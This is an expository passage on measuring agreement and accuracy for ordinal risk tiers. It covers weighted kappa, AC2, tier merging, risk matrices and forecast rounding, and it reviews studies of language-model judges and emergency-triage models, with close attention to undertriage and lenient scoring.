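| AC2, full scale (0 to IV) | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| AC2, grades in use (0 to II) | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Kappa for several raters, unweighted | 0.257 | 0.243 |

Two empty grades at the top of the scale therefore raised AC2 from 0.786 to 0.949 in the first round. Weighted kappa would not have changed, because a longer scale shrinks the observed and expected penalties equally. AC2 estimates chance agreement as

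T / (K(K − 1)) × the sum of p(1 − p) over all tiers

where p is the share of ratings in a tier and T is the sum of the credits for every possible pair of tiers. Adding the two empty grades barely changes this estimate. Working back from the published figures, the expected disagreement goes from about 0.53 to 0.55, while the observed disagreement drops to a quarter, from 0.112 to 0.028.

Krippendorff's alpha also penalizes squared distances, but it estimates chance agreement from how often the raters used each grade, much as kappa does. Its value was only 0.320. Grade 0 made up 66% of the first-round ratings, so someone who graded every scan 0 would have matched a randomly chosen rater 66% of the time. The published figures imply that two actual raters matched each other about 65% of the time.

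Szczepańska-Ciszewska and colleagues had chosen the full-scale analysis in advance, so they didn't pick it because it gave the higher result. They reported both results, told readers to give priority to the lower one, and said that their data could not establish reliability for grades III and IV. The same problem could easily arise on other risk scales, since the top tiers are often reserved for rare events.

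### Letting the data set the spacing

All these weights assume something about the distance between tiers, which an ordinal scale doesn't provide. Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, object to this on the same grounds as Stevens and propose a Closeness Evaluation Measure that takes the spacing from the data. Two tiers are close if few cases lie between them. When an assessor puts a case in tier i and its true tier is j, the credit is

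−log₂((half the cases in tier i + all cases from the next tier up to and including j) / all cases)

where "up to" means moving from i towards j, in whichever direction it lies. For a correct answer, only the first term remains. The final score is the total credit earned, divided by what a perfect assessor would earn.

Amigó and colleagues illustrate this with reviewers who grade research papers. In one set of 402 reviews, most grades are "weak accept", "undecided" or "weak reject", so those three tiers span most of the range in use, and mistaking a weak reject for a weak accept scores only 0.23. In another set, reviewers nearly always take a clear position, so the three middle tiers are almost empty and the same mistake scores 4.38.

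The measure improves on within-one accuracy because moving a wrong answer closer to the truth always raises the score. Unlike weighted kappa, it doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the tiers. On the worked table, the assessor scores 0.73 and always answering Medium scores 0.55, so this measure needs a baseline as much as exact accuracy does.

For risk tiers, it would be a strange choice to let frequency stand in for severity.

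Most risk scales have few cases in their top tiers, so the measure places those tiers close together. In the worked table, rating a Critical case High earns 56% of the credit for a correct answer, while rating a Low case Medium earns only 31%, even though the first mistake may well be more harmful.

### Language models as judges

AI researchers often have thousands of answers to grade, far more than people have time to mark, so they use one language model to grade another's output. Before relying on such a judge, they usually compare its grades with human grades on a sample. The agreement measure they choose affects whether the judge looks good enough to use.

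Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of these judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human verdicts, the judge picks the better answer or a tie. Raw agreement with the human verdicts exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. The highest kappa was only 0.511, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose raw agreement was 84.9%.

Norman and colleagues present this gap as a measure of how far raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by ignoring chance. The gap doesn't come from credit for near misses, because the verdicts have no tiers and the study used ordinary kappa.

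Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If both figures covered the same comparisons, Gemini's results would imply a chance agreement of about 69%. That is implausibly high, because Norman and colleagues describe the three verdicts as balanced, so chance agreement should be nearer a third.

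Medical researchers have the same difficulty comparing results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. The median raw agreement with experts was 0.83 across 13 studies that reported it, and the median kappa was 0.78 across 10. These medians come from different sets of studies, so the small gap between them doesn't show how much the two measures differ on the same data. In one study that reported both on the same data, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

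Verbal descriptions of agreement don't always match the statistics either. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model's severity grades for mental-health conversations with two experts' verdicts on whether each conversation was harmful. It describes the alignment as strong. Raw agreement was between 77.9% and 86.8%, but kappa was between 0.327 and 0.387, which the paper labels "fair".

### Judges on ordered severity scales

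Partial credit applies when the judge grades severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) used language models to grade factual errors on a nine-level scale, from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated) in half-point steps. On about 60,000 answers graded by two judges, linear kappa was 0.285 and quadratic kappa was 0.374. Three human experts graded 519 answers on the same scale, with pairwise quadratic kappas of 0.65 to 0.66.

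Wang suggests that having nine levels lowered the judges' kappa, but the human experts used the same nine. The comparison still favors the humans somewhat, because Wang chose the sample they graded to cover the whole range of severity, which tends to raise kappa. The judges also overstated severity more often. About a third of their grades of 2.0 were too severe, compared with 14% for the humans.

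Even so, when Wang used the grades to compare how severe 15 models' errors tended to be, the judges and the humans ranked the models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. Judges that are unreliable on single answers can still be useful when their grades are averaged over many answers.

Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes a minimum standard for judges that grade AI advice to professionals as high, medium or low on how well it fits the relevant policy and evidence. Before an institution used the grades, linear kappa between judge and experts would have to reach 0.61, the bottom of the "substantial" band. Specifying the weights matters because the assessor in the worked table would fail this test with a linear kappa of 0.52 but pass with quadratic weights.

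A small trial of the proposal also shows why kappa shouldn't be reported alone. The judge graded 57 rheumatology treatment plans twice. Its two grades for fit with policy matched exactly 84% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Its two grades for risk level matched 88% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.16. The judge had put 52 of the 57 plans in the high-risk tier, so random labels with the same frequencies would have matched about 84% of the time.

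The low kappa means that the sample had too little variety to show whether the judge could distinguish between levels of risk, not that the judge graded risk badly. Tempest-Walters expected this problem and requires reporting raw agreement alongside kappa. The trial measured only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and its agreement with independent experts has not yet been tested.

Weights can also make a judge seem to improve when its grades haven't changed. *IndicSafe* (2026) compares GPT-4o with human annotators on safety in South Asian languages. Switching to weighted kappa raised the average from 0.64 to 0.67 and the misinformation figure from 0.59 to 0.71. The judge's and annotators' labels were the same in both calculations, and only the credit for their disagreements changed, but the paper takes the increase as a sign that the safety judgments are "even more reliable".

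A judge can have a high overall kappa and still fail on one important tier. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three leading models graded the severity of actions taken by AI agents, and a computer program supplied the reference grades. Every judge matched the program exactly more than 85% of the time, with a quadratic kappa above 0.8. Yet all three were poor at recognizing severity level 6 and missed chains of escalating actions. The paper concludes that the program is still needed to catch them.

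### Near misses by safety judges

Some recent papers report how often a judge comes within one point of a human grade. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports this for a judge that grades how AI systems refuse risky requests from people in distress. On two of its criteria, psychological grounding and relevance, the judge's exact agreement with two human annotators was fairly low, but its grades were within one point of theirs 70% to 90% of the time.

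In the same paper, the judge tended to grade more generously than the annotators. On psychological grounding, its grades averaged 0.56 points above one annotator's and 0.94 above the other's. Within-one agreement can hide nearly all of a bias that size, because a judge that graded every answer exactly one point too high would still score 100%.

Correlations can hide an even larger bias. *FUSE* (2026) compares an AI judge with three experts in chemical and biological safety. The judge ranked models' defensive behaviour much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.777, but scored it 23.8 points higher on average. This bias may not matter when comparing two models, but it could easily put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

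Near-miss credit is easier to defend when human raters disagree with each other about as much as the judge disagrees with them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a judge to grade how well a proposed formula matches the structure of the true one, on a five-level scale. The judge matched the combined human grade exactly on 66.7% of 135 examples and was within one level on 98.5%. The paper argues that exact agreement understates the judge's quality and prefers to measure it by quadratic kappa, which was 0.84.

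The most persuasive evidence is the agreement between pairs of human graders, whose quadratic kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The same lenient measure applies to the human pairs and the judge, so the judge's result can't be due to leniency alone. *Chain of Risk* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison without near-miss credit. On a five-point severity scale, judges and humans agreed exactly on 84.7% of reasoning traces and 86.7% of final responses, slightly more often than two humans agreed with each other.

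People find neighbouring safety levels hard to separate. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted images, requests and AI responses into five safety levels, then asked annotators which item in a pair was riskier. When the items were one level apart, annotators chose the expected one 61.8% of the time, called a tie in 22.4% of cases and chose the other item in the rest. When the items were at least two levels apart, they chose the expected one 80.2% of the time.

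That supports some tolerance for one-level errors on this scale. But Wang and colleagues also report a lenient figure that counts ties as successes, raising the result for neighbouring levels from 61.8% to 84.2%. An annotator who called every pair a tie would score 100% on that measure.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, report near misses separately from the errors that worry them most. They compared GPT-5 with small judges that an organization could run on its own computers, using a five-level severity scale. Along with exact matches and one-level errors, they counted critical misses, cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high and the smaller judge rated low or pass.

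The smallest judge missed 44% of these severe cases, and Gautam and colleagues ruled it out. Two larger judges missed about 10%. When GPT-5 graded a second time, it missed 4% of the cases it had first rated as severe. The larger judges' exact agreement with GPT-5 was only modest, but most of their disagreements were by one level, and few crossed the line between critical and non-critical. Gautam and colleagues accepted them on that basis, although the test can't detect severe cases that GPT-5 also missed.

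## Merging tiers and moving their boundaries

Merging tiers can also raise an assessor's accuracy, even when the scorer gives no credit for near misses and the assessor's judgements stay the same. In the worked table, the assessor puts 60 of the 100 cases in the correct tier. If the scorer merges High and Critical, the three Critical cases rated High and the one High case rated Critical no longer count as errors, and exact accuracy rises to 64%. Merging Low and Medium instead removes 22 errors and raises accuracy to 82%. Merging both pairs leaves two tiers, "below High" and "High or above", and gives an accuracy of 86%.

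Statisticians call this category collapse, which Quan and Wang (2025) define as combining neighbouring response options so that fewer remain than the researchers originally measured. It can never lower exact accuracy. Merging tiers i and j adds

(n(i, j) + n(j, i)) / N

which is the share of cases that the assessor confused between the two. Correct cases stay correct, and nobody scores differences inside the new tier. The largest gain comes from merging the pair that the assessor mixes up most often, even if that is the distinction people most need.

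Merging also makes it easier to score well by guessing. Someone who always answered "below High" would score 80% on the two-tier scale, only 6 percentage points below the assessor's 86%. The table below shows every way of merging neighbouring tiers in the worked table.

| Tiers after merging | Exact accuracy | Best constant guess | Skill | Kappa | Linear kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low / Medium / High / Critical | 60% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
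| Low / Medium / High + Critical | 64% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Low / Medium + High / Critical | 73% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Low + Medium / High / Critical | 82% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Low / everything above | 78% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Below High / High or above | 86% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Below Critical / Critical | 95% | 95% | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Merging Low and Medium raises accuracy by 22 points but halves the assessor's skill, from 0.20 to 0.10. In the last three rows, the scale has a single threshold, which moves upwards. Accuracy climbs from 78% to 95% while skill falls from 0.56 to zero, because the upper tier becomes so rare that ignoring it barely lowers accuracy. Finley's tornado forecasts had the same problem.

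If the tiers divide a measured quantity, their designer can also put the thresholds where few cases lie. A forecast of 73 miles per hour for a storm that reaches 75 is an error if the threshold is 74, but not if it is 70 or 80. Anyone who can move thresholds after seeing the results can therefore turn some errors into correct answers. A forecaster's score can also change by accident, for instance if an AI developer rewrites its tiers between the forecast and the outcome.

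### Kappa can rise or fall

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which also rises when tiers merge. In the worked table, going from four tiers to two raises chance agreement from 37% to 72%, yet kappa still rises from 0.36 to 0.51. But Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in almost any table with three or more categories, merging some pair raises kappa and merging another pair lowers it.

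One example comes from Cohen's original paper on kappa. The parents of 200 children each chose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child. Fathers and mothers agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.492. Merging the first two descriptions raised agreement the most, to 82%, but lowered kappa to 0.308. Merging the last two raised agreement the least, to 78%, and gave the highest kappa, 0.560. Merging two categories raises kappa if raters confuse them more often, relative to chance, than they confuse categories in general.

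That proof allows mergers of any two categories, but on an ordered scale only neighbours can sensibly merge. In the worked table, all three mergers of neighbours raise ordinary kappa. *Additive Kappa can be Increased by Combining Adjacent Categories* (Warrens, 2015) shows that linear kappa on the full scale is a weighted average of its values after each possible merger of two neighbours. Unless those values are all equal, at least one merger raises linear kappa and at least one lowers it. In the worked table, merging Low and Medium lowers linear kappa from 0.52 to 0.46, even though it raises accuracy more than any other single merger.

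A researcher who chooses which tiers to merge after seeing the data can therefore nearly always report a better figure. In a table comparing the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, Warrens raised kappa from 0.182 to 0.406 by merging the last four of the five categories. Warrens warns against improving a scale by statistical criteria alone, since the merged categories may be more reliable but make less sense.

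### Collapsing five scores into three tiers

Which tiers are merged can also change which system looks best. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with a panel of 77 spine surgeons. The surgeons had voted on what studies of this surgery should report, with strong agreement on 82 items, moderate agreement on 16 and no consensus on 68.

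Each model gave every item a score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To compare these scores with the panel's three levels, İyigün and colleagues had to collapse five scores into three tiers. They tried three ways of doing so, with these results for weighted kappa:

| Scores in the bottom / middle / top tier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–2 / 3 / 4–5 (main analysis) | 0.191 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
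| 1–2 / 3–4 / 5 | 0.292 | 0.373 | 0.290 |
| 1–3 / 4 / 5 | 0.450 | 0.496 | 0.312 |

Claude ranks first in the main analysis, and Gemini ranks first in the other two. Only these two models swap places, between first and second, and GPT-5.2 is last in all three analyses, although the paper describes the order as reversed.

All three models scored lowest in the main analysis, probably because it merged scores of 4 and 5. Between 81% and 96% of each model's answers were a 4 or a 5, so merging them discarded most of the variation. Exact agreement with the panel was then between 50.6% and 51.8%, with GPT-5.2 the highest despite having the lowest kappa. Putting every item in the top tier would have matched the panel on 82 of 166 items, or 49.4%.

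İyigün and colleagues concluded that their data could not support any ranking of the models by agreement on tiers. They relied more on rank correlation, which compares the original scores with the percentage of surgeons who endorsed each item and needs no merging. By that measure, Gemini (0.709) was clearly ahead of Claude (0.622) and GPT-5.2 (0.565). They seem right to rely more on rank correlation, since all three ways of merging the five-point scores lose some of the information in them.

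### Cutting and stretching continuous scores

Wang and Dorans (2021) studied this problem for ETS, which runs the GRE, in *Impact of Categorization and Scaling on Classification Agreement and Prediction Accuracy Statistics*. They assumed two continuous measures of the same thing that follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that both are bell-shaped and linked by a correlation. They then worked out how measures of agreement and prediction accuracy change as the correlation varies and as they divide both continuous measures into fewer categories. This categorization affected every statistic they examined.

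The simplest case is easy to check. Suppose the two measures have a correlation of 0.8 and the scorer cuts both at the median. The share of cases that fall in the same half on both is

1/2 + arcsin(0.8) / π = 0.795

So the two-tier versions agree about 80% of the time, but their correlation is only 0.59. Kappa is also 0.59.

Wang and Dorans also found that rescaling predictions until their mean and spread match those of the outcomes raises both ordinary and quadratic kappa but makes the predictions less accurate. The best predictions vary less than the outcomes, because a good forecaster who is unsure stays close to the average.

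When predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome and nothing has been cut into tiers, stretching the predictions increases the average squared error from 0.36 to 0.40 of the outcome's variance, yet the continuous counterpart of quadratic kappa improves from 0.78 to 0.80. Once the scores are cut into tiers, stretching the predictions has the same effect as moving the thresholds closer to the average, so that more cases land in the extreme tiers. A developer who adjusted a scoring engine's thresholds to maximize kappa could therefore end up with worse predictions.

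### Grey zones between tiers

Raters sometimes disagree about where a threshold lies. In *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures*, Tran, Dolgun and Demirhan (2021) say a grey zone exists when raters can't or don't clearly separate two neighbouring tiers. Their example is a set of 85 breast X-rays that two radiologists sorted into normal, benign disease, suspected cancer and cancer.

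Radiologist A classified 29 films as "suspected cancer" and Radiologist B classified 16 that way. A called nine films suspected cancer that B called benign disease, while B called only one film suspected cancer that A called benign disease. Tran and colleagues suggest that A was being cautious to avoid missing a cancer.

The radiologists agreed on 54 films, or 64%, with an ordinary kappa of 0.473. If A had called those nine films benign, they would have agreed on 74%, with a kappa of 0.610. A different threshold between one pair of tiers could therefore explain much of the disagreement. Merging the two tiers would raise agreement to 75%, but kappa only to about 0.50. The scale would also no longer separate benign disease from suspected cancer.

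Tran and colleagues then simulated grey zones under 4,500 combinations of conditions. They varied the number of tiers from three to six, the sample size from 50 to 1,000 cases, how evenly the cases filled the tiers, and how well the raters agreed. They also tried five agreement coefficients with five sets of weights. For each combination, they measured how much the coefficient differed from its true value with and without a grey zone.

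Grey zones generally made the coefficients less accurate. The effect was small when the raters agreed closely, and hard to see in samples of 50. Accuracy falls with more tiers according to the paper's abstract but rises according to its conclusions, so the paper offers little guidance on how many tiers to use.

The paper recommends Gwet's AC2, or a similar coefficient called Brennan-Prediger's S, because grey zones affect them least. In the X-ray example, quadratic AC2 stayed between 0.840 and 0.869 across the real table and three hypothetical versions of it, while exact agreement ranged from 59% to 74%. AC2 varied so little partly because it gives so much credit to one-tier errors, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how often the radiologists choose the same tier.

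### What a coarse scale costs its users

In the worked table, the two-tier scale puts 86 cases "below High", but ten of them are really High or Critical. A user would have to recheck all 86 to find those ten. On the original scale, the assessor had labelled all ten Medium, so the user could have found them by rechecking only the 38 Medium cases. The merger that raised accuracy to 86% therefore more than doubled the work of finding the assessor's most serious mistakes.

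Coarse tiers cause further trouble when people combine them. Many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid with tiers of likelihood along one side, tiers of severity along the other, and a risk rating in each cell. In 2008 the risk analyst Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids and found that typical ones can correctly and clearly rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

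Part of the reason is that very different hazards get the same rating. In a matrix with two tiers on each side, cut at a 50% likelihood and a loss of $500,000, a hazard below both cuts is Low, a hazard above only one is Medium and a hazard above both is High. A 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a 49% chance of losing $490,000 are therefore both Low, although the expected loss is $100 for the first and about $240,000 for the second.

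The matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose each hazard's probability plus its loss in millions of dollars equals 0.75, so more likely hazards have smaller losses. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 is rated Low and has an expected loss of $140,000. A 65% chance of losing $100,000 is rated Medium, but its expected loss is only $65,000. In this group, every Medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every Low one, so a manager using the matrix to pick the larger risk from a Medium and a Low hazard would do worse than by flipping a coin, because the matrix would always be wrong.

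Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that negative correlations between likelihood and impact are quite common, since many organizations face both frequent small problems and rare large ones. It is harder to say how often real matrices do worse than chance, because that depends on where the hazards fall on the grid. Expected loss is also a simple yardstick, and a company that could survive many small losses but not one large one might reasonably rank its hazards differently.

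### Rounding forecasters' probabilities

The best measurement of how much accuracy is lost by using coarse categories comes from geopolitical forecasting. US intelligence analysts often express likelihood in words, such as "likely", or in levels of confidence. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when expressed this way. It used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

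The volunteers had given their forecasts as percentages. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, for example, every forecast above 50% became 75%. They then compared Brier scores, which measure squared error, before and after rounding. The table shows the average increase in error.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
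|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding raised the best forecasters' errors by the largest percentages, partly because those errors were so small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives 98% to something that happens, rounding to 75% raises the squared error from 0.0004 to 0.0625, which is still small but about 156 times as large. A few questions like this can dominate an average, so the median is probably a fairer guide. The superforecasters' median increase was 10% with seven bins, 55% with three and 142% with two.

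Coarse bins make these forecasters look worse, whereas merging tiers made the assessor in the worked table look better, because the two methods coarsen different things. Friedman and colleagues coarsened only the forecasts and still compared them with what happened, so the lost detail counted against the forecasters. A scorer who merges tiers coarsens both the assessor's labels and the true tiers, so mistaking one merged tier for another no longer counts as an error.

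### How many tiers the evidence supports

Defenders of coarse scales reply that finer ones would imply a precision that nobody has. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticizes matrices but acknowledges that people value them most when there is little or no data. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from an intelligence textbook about how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction".

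Psychometricians also disagree about merging categories. *Combining and Splitting Categories* describes three schools of thought. The first holds that no one should merge a scale's categories afterwards, because people answered the scale as its designer defined it. The second regards the categories as arbitrary and sees no harm in regrouping them. The third treats the number of categories as something to investigate, which seems the most useful approach for risk tiers.

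In *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985) simulated two raters using scales of 2 to 100 points, holding their exact agreement fixed as the number of points changed. They did 10,000 runs for each set of conditions. Chance-corrected agreement was always lowest with two categories, rose steadily up to seven, and barely changed after that. With 60% exact agreement, it was 0.54 at seven categories and 0.59 at 100.

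The curve probably flattens because chance agreement has little further to fall, not because raters can't use more than seven categories. If chance agreement is simply 1/K for K categories, correcting 60% agreement for it gives 0.53 with seven categories and 0.60 with 100, almost the same as the simulation. Real raters also wouldn't keep matching 60% of the time on a 100-point scale, so the result is limited evidence about human judgement.

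A better test is to collect fine-grained judgements and see how far a scorer can coarsen them before accuracy suffers. For each forecaster, Friedman and colleagues found the smallest number of bins that allowed rounding without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters needed 11.3 bins on average. For other forecasters, the paper's regressions imply only three or four, which supports the case for coarse scales for most people. Rounding slightly improved the typical result for ordinary forecasters' most extreme forecasts, presumably because many were overconfident.

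These are minimum figures, since a small loss of accuracy is hard to detect in someone who has made few forecasts. The forecasts were also made only 76 days ahead on average. The evidence may well support fewer distinctions for events years away, but this study can't show how many.

The same test works for risk tiers if the scorer compares the labels with something that doesn't change when tiers merge, such as how many patients died or how much money a hazard cost. If cases in two neighbouring tiers turn out alike, merging the tiers loses little information. In the worked table, the scorer can compare the lower labels with whether each case was truly High or above. Ten of the 38 cases labelled Medium were truly High or above, compared with none of the 48 labelled Low, so those two labels are worth keeping separate.

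The top two labels are harder to judge because only two cases were labelled Critical, far too few to show whether the assessor can tell Critical from High. One of those two was truly Critical, compared with three of the 12 labelled High. An organization could merge the two tiers until it had more cases, but the merged scale, with its accuracy of 64%, would no longer identify Critical cases.

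## One-tier errors that change the decision: evidence from medicine

People sort risks into tiers mainly to decide what to do about them. Suppose the worked table describes patients, and a clinic treats everyone rated High or above and sends the rest home. Rating a Low patient Medium doesn't change what the clinic does, but rating a High patient Medium sends home someone who needed treatment. Both ratings are off by one tier, so within-one accuracy counts both as correct.

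Of the assessor's 39 near misses, 26 make no difference to who gets treated. The other 13 cross the threshold between Medium and High. Nine are High patients rated Medium, who miss out on treatment, and four are Medium patients rated High, who get treatment they didn't need. These two kinds of error rarely do equal harm, so the direction of an error matters as well as its size.

A large error can also matter less than a small one. If the clinic treated everyone rated Medium or above, it would still treat the Critical case rated Medium, the assessor's only two-tier error, but it would not treat the ten Medium cases rated Low, which are one-tier errors.

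### Sensitivity and specificity

Medical researchers describe performance at a threshold with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of cases truly at or above the threshold that the assessor also places there. Specificity is the share of cases truly below the threshold that the assessor places below it. In the worked table, 20 cases are truly High or above and 80 are not, so at that threshold

sensitivity = 10 / 20 = 50%

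specificity = 76 / 80 = 95%

An assessor with 99% within-one accuracy therefore misses half the patients who need treatment. Within-one scoring counts nine of the ten misses as correct.

Sensitivity and specificity each use only one group of patients, so a large number of easy cases below the threshold can't hide failures above it. Always answering Medium gives a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

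An assessor can usually raise sensitivity by lowering specificity, or the reverse. If this assessor moved every label up a tier (leaving Critical where it is), sensitivity would rise to 100% and specificity would fall to 60%. Exact accuracy would drop from 60% to 23%, and within-one accuracy from 99% to 84%. A clinic that feared missed cases far more than unnecessary treatment might still prefer the raised labels, despite their much lower accuracy on both measures.

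### Undertriage and overtriage

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency on arrival, and many in the United States use the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI), in which level 1 is the most urgent. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a level 1 patient as needing a life-saving intervention immediately, and a level 2 patient as being at high risk but not yet needing resuscitation. Levels 3 to 5 depend mainly on how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will probably need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

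Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than they need, which can delay their care. Overtriage means giving a more urgent level than they need, which takes staff and beds away from other patients.

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) measured undertriage and overtriage at 21 Californian emergency departments, using records of 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020. They compared the level staff assigned with the care the patient later received. Staff undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%.

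Dangerous errors occurred in 3.3% of all visits, but they could still be common among critically ill patients, because most visitors were not critically ill. Staff gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical care of some kind. That is the sensitivity at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, where specificity was 83.4%.

Results were worse for the roughly 28,000 patients who needed a life-saving intervention within an hour of arriving. Staff gave level 1 to 39.1% of them, level 2 to 46.8%, and a less urgent level to the remaining 14.1%. Within-one accuracy for this group would be 86%, more than twice the exact accuracy of 39.1%.

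The choice of denominator also matters when hospitals set limits on these errors. Trauma systems aim to keep undertriage at or below 5% and overtriage at or below 35% (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*). The Californian figures would meet both goals as shares of all visits, but 34% of the patients who needed critical care were undertriaged.

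Not all of these errors did harm. Sax and colleagues suggest that about two-thirds of the undertriage may have been less clinically important. Their method also relies on hindsight, since it counts a patient who seemed stable at triage and collapsed half an hour later as undertriaged, even if no nurse could have predicted the collapse.

Some one-level errors plausibly had consequences, though. The most common undertriage error was assigning level 3 to a patient who should have been level 2. In about 12,000 of these visits, the patient needed concentrated dextrose, a treatment for low blood sugar, and more than half of those patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Sax and colleagues suggest that assigning them to level 2 might have led staff to check and treat their blood sugar sooner.

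### Similar accuracy, different errors

Two assessors can make about the same number of errors but pose very different risks. Aljohani and colleagues tested small language models on 353 children's emergency visits, using the nurses' ESI levels as the reference. When the models read the original triage notes, Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the nurses on 59% of visits and MedGemma-4B-IT on 58%. But Qwen undertriaged 6% of the children, while MedGemma undertriaged 30%.

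A change that improves overall accuracy can make the more dangerous errors more common. With short clinical summaries instead of the original notes, Qwen's total error rate fell from 59% to 52%, but its undertriage rate rose from 6% to 21%. A hospital that chose between the formats by exact accuracy would pick the summaries, and more than three times as many children would get too low a priority.

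### Language models as triage assistants

Several recent studies count some near misses as correct, depending on the direction of the error. Gaber and colleagues gave language models 2,000 real cases from a hospital database and scored each predicted ESI level on exact accuracy and on what they called range accuracy. Range accuracy also accepted a level one step too urgent, but never one that was not urgent enough.

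With vital signs included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.4% on exact accuracy and 82.4% on range accuracy. A version that could also search medical abstracts scored slightly higher on exact accuracy (65.8%) but lower on range accuracy (77.2%). It made fewer errors, but more of them were undertriage or overtriage by at least two levels. Adding vital signs similarly raised exact accuracy for all four systems but lowered range accuracy for three.

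This is a better form of leniency than ordinary within-one accuracy, because it doesn't accept undertriage. But a simple baseline can still score well on it, as a larger study shows. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to triage 10,030 cases from the same database and used almost the same lenient measure. The table compares the model's results with those of always guessing level 2, which are calculated from the published counts. The model's within-one accuracy also comes from the published figures.

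| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Always level 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact accuracy | 57.5% | 48.6% |
| Exact or one level too urgent | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| Within-one accuracy | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 39.6% |

Always guessing level 2 beats the model on both lenient measures and on undertriage. Every patient in the sample was later admitted to hospital, so nearly all were at levels 1 to 3, within one level of that guess.

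Breaking the model's errors down by the patient's recorded level shows where it went wrong:

| Recorded level | Cases | Exact | Too low a priority | Too high a priority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,185 | 32.9% | 67.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 4,872 | 82.8% | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 3,930 | 34.1% | 0.2% | 65.6% |
| 4 or 5 | 43 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The model put most patients at level 2. It undertriaged two-thirds of the level 1 patients, nearly always by a single level, so within-one accuracy for these sickest patients was 98%. Sensitivity was 33% and specificity about 96% for separating level 1 from the rest, compared with 91% and only about 34% for separating levels 1 and 2 from the rest. The model therefore tended to undertriage at the first threshold and overtriage at the second, so neither "cautious" nor "incautious" describes it overall.

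In a smaller test, the same system often named the dangerous condition and still chose level 2. One patient, a man in his sixties, had back pain, leg weakness and loss of bowel control, and the hospital had put him at level 1. In each of 20 runs, the system listed a serious spinal cause but assigned level 2. It did the same with a young woman who had fever, headache and a stiff neck, naming meningitis every time.

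These disagreements aren't necessarily mistakes. The triage nurses could see the patients and measure their vital signs, which the model couldn't do. Heerschap and colleagues also didn't have an independent expert check the recorded levels.

It isn't clear how best to stop a model from assigning the middle levels too often. *ALLMTS* (2026) attributes this to relying on a model's own knowledge instead of external rules. Its system scored 98% on 50 scenarios, while the method used by Gaber and colleagues scored 58% with the same underlying model, GPT-5.2. But Heerschap and colleagues tested a tool that combined a statistical model with structured questions, and it undertriaged 29.8% of cases, more than twice as many as GPT-5.2 alone.

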